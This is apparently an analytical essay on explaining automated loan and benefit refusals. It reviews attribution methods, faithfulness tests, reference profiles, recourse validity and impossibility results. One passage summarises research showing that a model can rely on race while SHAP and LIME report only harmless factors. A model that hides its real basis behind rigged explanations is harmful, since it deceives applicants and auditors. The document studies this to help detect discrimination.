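- **The method.** They applied four methods to one prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave considerable weight to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains.
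- **The counterfactual.** On the German credit data, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations.
- **The model.** Two models of diabetes agreed on 94 percent of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy.
- **The reference data.** In an artificial example, comparing a person with her own group instead of the whole population moved almost all of the credit from one factor to the other.

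Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, but they see this as the problem because the company chooses what to measure. A regulator could limit that choice by prescribing a method and a reference profile, but the company would still choose the model.

They also claim that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. They may be right about rankings of factors, but some other statements about a decision are less arbitrary. For example, a £15,000 raise either would or wouldn't have changed the result, and anyone with access to the model can check which. The company can only choose which of these facts to report.

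Some companies might rig the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can build a model that relies on a protected trait such as race while these common explanation tools report only harmless factors. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to counter such manipulation. But the rigged models in the 2019 paper still made biased decisions, so an auditor could have found the discrimination by comparing how they treated each group.

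Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to be able to submit cases and see the results. Once she can do that, she can test for discrimination with cases she chooses and ignore the company's explanations. Her tests may resemble the ones behind a counterfactual explanation, but the company no longer selects what to show her. This is a good argument for giving examiners access to models, but it doesn't help an applicant whose case no examiner takes up. The company's letter may be the only information that applicant has.

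Bordt and colleagues expect models that people can read directly to be harder to misrepresent, but they know of no research that tests this in a dispute.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

If explanations reliably helped people notice a model's errors, they would be valuable even though companies can choose which explanation to give. Experiments have found mixed results on whether they help, and much seems to depend on whether people can check the explanation for themselves.

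*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports one of the most favourable results. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with one of four kinds of help from an AI system.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
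| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60 percent of the questions. People who saw only its answers therefore did worse than the AI, while those who read the language model's explanations did better. The published statistics also imply that there were only about 80 participants, or 20 for each kind of help, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The LSAT is also unusually favourable to explanations, because a reader can check an argument against the text of the question, whereas a loan officer has no similar way to check whether an applicant will repay.

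In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus information about its bias. The bias information made their decisions fairer. But the researchers generated it with random numbers, so the experiment tested how people respond to such information, not whether a real tool would supply it correctly.

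Explanations can also make people trust wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people thought aloud while using a language model, followed by a larger, preregistered experiment. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, including incorrect ones. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model gave sources. *Is That Clear?* (2026) similarly summarises earlier research as showing that explanations can lead people to accept both good and bad advice without improving their joint performance with the AI.

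This is a problem for a lender that has a language model explain its recommendations to loan officers. Fluent reasons may make an officer less likely to object, and contradictions will alert her only if the model produces them. Linking each claim to the payslip or bank statement behind it would probably help more, since she could then check it.

In many of the older experiments Buijsman reviews, showing people feature importance scores or counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve their decisions. He suspects that these explanations failed to make the systems understandable, since participants who saw them often couldn't predict the systems' outputs any better. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce overreliance. In another study, people solving puzzles with a chatbot relied on it more if it gave only answers, and they kept relying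 on it after its accuracy fell.

Buijsman's review also weakens London's case for judging a system by its accuracy. In one experiment, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent with an AI that was 86 percent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the AI's. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates and did worse with an AI that was 85 percent accurate than with one that was 75 percent accurate, apparently because the better system made them less attentive. A bank that tested only its model could therefore misjudge the quality of its loan officers' final decisions, so it would have to test the officers and the model together.

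Most of these experiments study the person making the decision, not the person affected by it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, participants acted as loan officers and decided on applications with different kinds of AI help. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) put people in the position of applicants and patients, but it studied how they judged the explanations, and an applicant may like an explanation that doesn't help her appeal. There seems to be little controlled evidence on whether explanations help people contest decisions successfully, although helping them do so is one of the main reasons for requiring explanations.

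### One applicant among many

Statistical testing can show that a lender's decisions are biased against a group, but not which members were refused because of that bias, and better data cannot remove this limitation. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups with identical finances, and approves 6,000 from one group and 5,600 from the other. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. If the lender's bias only turned approvals into refusals, about 400 people in the second group were refused because of it. But the lender refused 4,400 people in that group, and the test can't identify which of them are the 400. A randomly chosen person among those refused has about a 9 percent chance of being one of them.

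A clean audit can't show whether an individual decision was correct. A lender with equal approval rates across groups may still have refused someone because a clerk entered her income incorrectly.

An audit can give an applicant reason to suspect a problem. Rerunning her application with only her group changed can sometimes show that the problem affected her, so she might need both.

### Something to argue against

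An appeal is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what she is appealing against. Buijsman notes that a person can accept all the facts in her file and still disagree with what the decision-maker concluded from them. A lender might correctly record that an applicant changed jobs twice in a year and treat this as a sign of instability, although both moves were promotions. Publishing the model's accuracy, or even giving her a copy of her data, would not tell her that she needed to explain the job changes.

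Henin and Le Métayer propose getting around this by having the person suggest a different decision rule and requiring the system to defend its own rule against it. Buijsman thinks this would be difficult with an opaque model, because nobody knows exactly where the model's rule differs from the one the person prefers.

An appeal can also be a fresh decision. A loan officer could read the whole file and decide again without knowing the model's reasons. This would correct some mistakes, but the applicant still wouldn't know which facts to add. The officer might also defer to the model's decision if she can see it. The bank could reduce that risk by hiding the decision until she has recorded her own.

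Górski would accept much of this, since he wants applicants to receive arguments they can challenge. The objection applies more to people who think testing can replace individual reasons altogether.

### Reasons written after the decision

A legally sound justification may have nothing to do with why a decision was made. Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan because of her postcode, and the loan officer writing the refusal letter notices that her debts are high. The officer could convincingly justify the refusal by citing the debts and the bank's lending policy. If the model would have approved someone with the same debts in another postcode, the letter would conceal the reason for the refusal. The applicant might pay off her debts and be no closer to getting a loan.

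Górski's comparison with judges doesn't fully answer this objection. Having to write reasons limits what a judge can decide, because she has to find a lawful argument for the result and may change her mind if she can't. If the bank has already adopted the model's refusal and the officer only writes the letter, her search for reasons can't change the decision. The comparison works better if the officer can overrule the model and must do so when she can't justify its output.

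Language models make such letters easy to produce. Górski suggests having a model write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of technical explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against invented claims. A rule could check that the applicant's debts exceed a limit in the lending policy, but not that the debts contributed to the refusal.

A justification alone would also not satisfy Regulation B or the ruling in CK's case, which require disclosure of the real basis for the decision. A lender could meet those duties and justify the refusal by testing which factors changed the model's decision, then arguing that the law allows it to rely on them. If it can't make that argument, it has a reason to reverse the refusal.

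Buijsman goes further and advises against systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. A bank could instead use an opaque model to find missing documents or flag inconsistent figures, and have a loan officer weigh the evidence. She could then explain a refusal by giving her own reasons, without having to explain the model. The bank would lose some of the speed that makes automated lending attractive, and the officer's account of her reasons could still be inaccurate.

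## Which factors count as the main ones when several combine

A lender has to decide what "main" means before it can name the main factors in a refusal. The views described so far differ partly because they define the term differently. For the toy applicant, who has both a missed payment and a low income, each of four definitions gives a different answer.

| Meaning of "main factor" | Answer for the toy applicant |
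|---|---|
| It contributes most to the score | The missed payment, with 3 of the 5 points |
| It is sufficient, so it guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are | Neither factor alone, only the two together |
| It is necessary, so the lender would have approved her without it | Each of the two factors |
| It is the most worth correcting | Income, since she cannot undo a missed payment |

SHAP and scorecard points use the first meaning. Counterfactual explanations use the third, which Wachter and colleagues take from a philosophical account of belief. On that account, a fact explains a person's belief if she would stop holding the belief once the fact changed.

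### Three tests that prefer different explanations

Requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle which meaning to use, because all four answers are accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the tests researchers use to measure faithfulness differ in the same way. It begins with three tests, in which *x* is the input and *s* is a score that is higher when the model supports the decision more strongly.

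*Infidelity* applies to explanations that give every factor a number. It measures how well those numbers predict what happens when someone changes the input:

infidelity = average of ( φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)] )²

Here *I* is a change to the input, and φ·*I* is the change in score that the attributions φ predict. A lower result is better.

The other two tests apply to explanations that name a set of factors, *R*:

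sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the named factors are kept. The drop should be small if those factors are enough to produce the decision. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when they are removed, which should be a lot if the decision depends on them.

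Suppose the toy lender gives the missed payment as its only reason for a refusal, and we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. An applicant with only a missed payment gets the loan, so sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible result. The applicant also gets the loan if we remove the missed payment, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 0 = 1, the best possible result.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four yes-or-no factors and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

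| Attributions to factors 1 to 4 | Two highest factors | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each test. The attributions in the top row match the effect of removing each factor alone, but factors 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1. Factors 2 and 3 by themselves produce 7, more than either of the other two pairs. Removing factors 3 and 4 together lowers the score the most, because factors 1 and 2 produce so little without them.

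More careful measurement would not resolve this disagreement, because the numbers in the table are exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests evaluate different claims. A lender that lists two factors might mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it, and the list alone doesn't show which. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the test should fit the explanation's purpose. That is sensible, but a company that chooses its own test could pick whichever one its explanations pass, so a regulator would probably need to specify the test in advance.

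### How a bank can select its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*:

1. Combine closely related facts into groups, such as several measures of overdue debt.
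2. Choose a *reference profile*, which is a set of facts that the lender would approve.
3. Use the Shapley formula to divide the difference in log-odds of default between the refused applicant and the reference profile among the groups.
4. Name the groups with the largest shares in the notice.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers. A neural network estimated the risk of default from ten facts, and the lender refused anyone above 25 percent. The reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each fact, had an estimated risk of 1.6 percent. The table shows each group's share of the difference in estimated risk between this profile and each of two refused applicants. A negative share means that the facts in that group lowered the applicant's risk relative to the reference.

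| Group | Applicant with a 29.4% risk | Applicant with an 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Overdue accounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Share of available credit in use | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |

Grouping the facts affects which reasons appear. Without grouping, the two largest contributions for the higher-risk applicant came from the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and the total amount overdue. A notice with two reasons would therefore have listed overdue debt twice and left out her short credit history.

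But grouping also hides detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large Shapley contribution from a group of facts about revolving credit does not show whether the problem was high use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit. The lender still has to decide which one to write in the notice.

### Why the reference profile matters

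The choice of reference profile can change the ranking of factors even in a very simple model. Suppose a lender adds 1 point for each late payment and half a point for each credit inquiry, and refuses an applicant with three late payments and five inquiries. Compared with someone who has neither, her late payments account for 3 points and her inquiries for 2.5, so late payments are the main reason. Compared with a typical applicant who barely passed, with two late payments and one inquiry, her late payments account for 1 point and her inquiries for 2, so inquiries are the main reason.

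The lower-risk applicant in the Wells Fargo example had log-odds of default of −0.88. The lender would have approved her at −1.10, so she missed approval by about 0.22. The reference profile's log-odds were −4.12, so the procedure explained a gap of 3.24, about 15 times the gap that kept her from getting the card.

The main reason given was her short credit history, which only time can fix. But her three inquiries in the past year contributed about 1.0 to her log-odds, and the model's response to inquiries was close to linear. One fewer inquiry would probably have been enough.

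Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference profile, and they discuss several. Lenders commonly use the best or nearly the best value of every factor, but medians might be more reasonable. A lender could also use the closest profile it would approve, or the closest one that differs only in facts the applicant can change. Nair and colleagues see two difficulties with using the closest profile. The line between approval and refusal is estimated from data, and a reference that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

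Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference point close to the approval line, since a notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her. The Regulation B commentary allows a comparison with applicants who barely passed, which fits this view, but it also lets US lenders use the average of all applicants, which is less informative.

### Factors that count only together

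A good reference profile does not settle how to treat factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of her available credit) raise her log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. A delinquency, or seriously late payment, adds 3 by itself, and credit inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5.

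| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally between the two factors that produce it. A notice that lists two reasons would therefore name delinquency and inquiries, and omit the two factors that would help her most if corrected. If her recorded utilization was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

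The omission can determine whether she gets the loan. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose problems total more than 6. Correcting her utilization alone would lower her total to 5.5, and the lender would approve her. Correcting only the delinquency would leave her at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave her at 7. If she followed the notice, she would have to correct both problems to get the loan.

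There is still a case for splitting the joint effect, because the reductions in the right-hand column count it twice and so add up to 13.5 instead of the 9.5 being explained. Shapley values avoid this double counting. Using them makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but Regulation B doesn't define the phrase that way, and creditors don't have to state how much each reason contributed.

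Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail too. Suppose the lender adds 4 if an applicant has a short history, high utilization or both. Someone with both would gain nothing by correcting only one, so this ranking would give each factor 0 and might leave out the largest penalty in her file. Shapley values would give each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose only that lenders justify their use of Shapley values, and don't propose a replacement.

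A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem in this small example, but it could still leave out important combinations when a model uses dozens of factors.

### Refusals with several independent grounds

When an applicant has two problems that are each enough for a refusal, an explanation that names only one can mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family's assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets were too high. This was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

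The explanation would do well on most existing tests. It accurately describes a rule that applied, and it would help a reader predict that other families with high assets will be refused, so it could have a positive simulatability gain. It does not have what Arunkumar V calls *recourse validity*. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. In symbols, if *D* is the decision rule, *x* is the application and Δ is the set of cited facts that the person may change, the explanation is valid if

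there is a *y* such that *D*(*y*) = approve, and *y* equals *x* on every fact outside Δ.

The condition about what the person is asking for excludes answers such as telling a student to apply for a different kind of aid.

Before any model writes an explanation, we can work out from the rules whether a true reason will fail. A set of facts is a *ground* if it guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are and no smaller part of it does. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every ground. If it cites no fact from a ground, that ground still guarantees refusal after the person changes everything the explanation cites.

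The toy lender has one ground, the missed payment and low income together, so citing either fact is enough. The housing family has two grounds with nothing in common, so citing only one always fails. The applicant with four problems also has two grounds. Both include her short history and high utilization, but one adds the delinquency and the other adds the inquiries, so citing her utilization alone is enough.

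### How often language models give usable reasons

Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Three determine eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. The rules made the decisions, and the models wrote 141,750 explanations of them. In six of the seven sets, at least 95 percent of refusals with several grounds could not be reversed by addressing any single correct reason. In the remaining set, the grounds shared a fact, so addressing one reason was enough.

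When a refusal had only one ground, checking whether an explanation cited a true reason was a good way to tell whether it offered recourse. The check had an AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for the smaller open models. When a refusal had several grounds, the AUC was 0.49 across all 20 models. Of the 17,859 explanations that cited at least one complete ground, 37 percent would still leave the person refused if they acted on them.

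Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty. When Arunkumar V asked three of them whether the reasons were correct, they scored 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their scores separated valid from invalid explanations with an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.62. When asked instead whether changing the cited facts would lead to approval, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so asking the right question helps only if the judge is capable enough to answer it.

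The table shows what share of explanations were recourse-valid when the rules could support a refusal on several grounds. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences. A second version also told the model to name every rule that caused the refusal.

| Models | Default prompt | Told to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% | 84–98% |
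| 5 models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92–99% | 96–99% |

The extra instruction raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 23 to 84 percent. It also made explanations longer and usually less precise, since models cited more facts that had played no part in the refusal. Letting models reason before answering also raised the scores of four open models, from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent. But even the strongest models, the five from Anthropic and OpenAI, averaged only 84 percent on refusals with four or more grounds.

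Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even a change it doesn't suggest. An explanation could pass just by citing every fact the person can change. Arunkumar V therefore asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, then applied the models' advice, which led to approval only 17 to 21 percent of the time.

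These percentages don't describe real applicants, because the study drew its cases from all possible combinations of facts, including rare ones. The rules also impose absolute bars, whereas many credit models add up points. But a lender whose policy has several absolute bars faces the same problem. If five bars apply to an applicant and the lender lists only four, following the Regulation B commentary's advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, the applicant could correct everything in the notice and be refused again.

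A lender can avoid this by calculating the grounds from its own rules and giving those grounds to the language model that writes the letter. When Arunkumar V did so, three of the smaller models produced recourse-valid explanations about 95 percent of the time.

### Attribution methods that disagree

When a credit model has no written rules, the lender has to estimate which factors mattered, and the common methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against it under another. The interviewees expected the methods to agree on the top factors, their order and whether each one raised or lowered the model's output, but they didn't expect identical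 numbers.

Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of factors in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

If two methods share three of their top five factors, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures count a shared factor only if it has the same rank, the same direction or both.

The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores from seven factors, feature agreement was relatively high and agreement on rank was lower. Some of the feature agreement was inevitable, because any two lists of five factors out of seven must share at least three. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the full rankings were negatively correlated for more than one defendant. The methods disagreed even more on German credit records, which have 20 factors. On news articles, where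 each word is a factor, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten top words.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. Some methods estimate how quickly the output changes as a factor changes, while SHAP takes the difference between the output and a reference output and divides it among the factors. For the lender that adds 1 point per late payment and half a point per inquiry, a method of the first kind would rank late payments first, but SHAP would rank inquiries first if the reference were the applicant who barely passed.

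Practitioners seem to have no principled way to choose. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up survey, they either relied on arbitrary rules, such as using their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Even a single explanation method can rank factors differently after a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. These factors are closely related, so equally accurate models can rely mainly on either one. If the model is trained 20 times, changing only the random starting point, SHAP may rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. The paper proves that when factors are correlated in this way, no ranking can always reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. It also reports unstable rankings in 68 percent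 of 77 public datasets.

The proposed remedy is to average each factor's SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and report factors as tied when their order isn't stable. This is useful for learning which factors predict default in general, but less suitable for a notice, because the average may not describe the model used to refuse the applicant. The theorem also concerns a factor's importance across all cases, not its contribution to one decision. If two models rely on different factors, a notice based on either could be accurate, although the applicant might reasonably object that chance determined which one she received.

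### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more basic limitation. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over the reference cases:

Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(reference cases)

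An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each factor, each factor's attribution depends only on that factor's function. SHAP and the calculation in the Wells Fargo procedure have both properties.

The theorem concerns people who use attributions to work out how the model would respond if a factor changed, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk. Let *p* be the chance of a correct conclusion that a person can guarantee for every model in which income raises risk near the applicant's current income, and let *q* be the equivalent chance for every model in which it lowers risk. With a complete and linear method,

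*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the attributions and flipped a coin would achieve ½ + ½ = 1, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

A model with one factor shows why. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and the reference income is £60,000. In one model, risk falls steadily from 5 points at £30,000 to 3 points at £60,000. In another, it starts at 5, rises to 6 at £35,000 and then falls to 3 at £60,000. Completeness requires her income to have an attribution of 5 − 3 = 2 in both models. But a £5,000 raise would lower her risk in the first model and increase it in the second, and nobody could tell from the attribution which would happen.

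The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The factor varies continuously around the person's value, and at least some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes under consideration.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour in question near the person with different straight-line behaviour further away. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

The toy lender doesn't meet the first assumption because its factors have only two values each. Linear models don't meet the second, and attributions generally describe them correctly. A lender can also restrict a more complex model. Nair and colleagues required, for instance, that their neural network's predicted risk never fall as the number of overdue accounts rose. This settles the direction of the effect in advance, but not how large a change the applicant needs.

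The theorem concerns only guarantees that hold for every model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that attributions work well for the models people actually train. First, for curves chosen at random from a very simple family, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained neural networks on standard datasets and checked the attributions against the networks' responses. SHAP was close to random guessing both at predicting whether to raise or lower a factor and at identifying which factors affected the output. Methods based only on small changes to the person's data, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

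Attributions are still useful for dividing up a score, which a complete method does by definition, but the theorem means that a lender shouldn't infer from a large attribution that changing the factor would help. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend changing the factor and running the model repeatedly, the method that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed for answering questions about a decision.

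### Matching the meaning to the purpose

To correct errors, an applicant needs to know every entry that counted against her and the value the lender recorded for it. A short ranking by share of the score can omit a misreported utilization figure, as in the example with four problems. A list of necessary factors can omit every error. If the housing agency had wrongly recorded both the family's assets and its ownership of a home, neither error would be necessary for the refusal, because the other would have caused it anyway. The list would include neither, but the family would have to find and correct both.

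Detecting discrimination requires knowing whether a protected trait contributed at all. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected that requiring lenders to give reasons would discourage them from discriminating, which works only if the reasons reflect the real basis of the decision. But a trait can affect many people's scores without ranking among the main factors. The lender that secretly adds 1 point for race would give an applicant with all three disadvantages 3 points for the missed payment, 2 for low income and 1 for race, so a notice with two reasons would leave race out. Race also isn't necessary for her refusal, since the other two factors give her 5 points, which is enough to refuse her.

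An auditor would do better to change the trait in many applications and compare both the scores and the decisions. Attributions are a poor substitute for this test, particularly for proxies. Bilodeau and colleagues' result means that an attribution of zero for average income in the applicant's neighbourhood would not prove that the model ignores it. Caraker and colleagues add that when a proxy is correlated with legitimate factors, a SHAP audit's conclusion can depend on the random starting point of training.

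For recourse, the applicant needs a set of changes she can make that together address every ground for refusal. Before sending the letter, the lender should run the model with all of those changes and check that they are compatible. For example, the housing family might sell its home to satisfy one rule, but the proceeds could push its assets further above the limit set by the other.

Sometimes nothing an applicant can change would lead to approval. In the three benefit programmes that Arunkumar V studied, between 45 and 86 percent of the possible refusals with several grounds rested on facts that applicants could not change, such as their immigration status. Applicants need to know when this is the case so that they can challenge the rule or look for help elsewhere.
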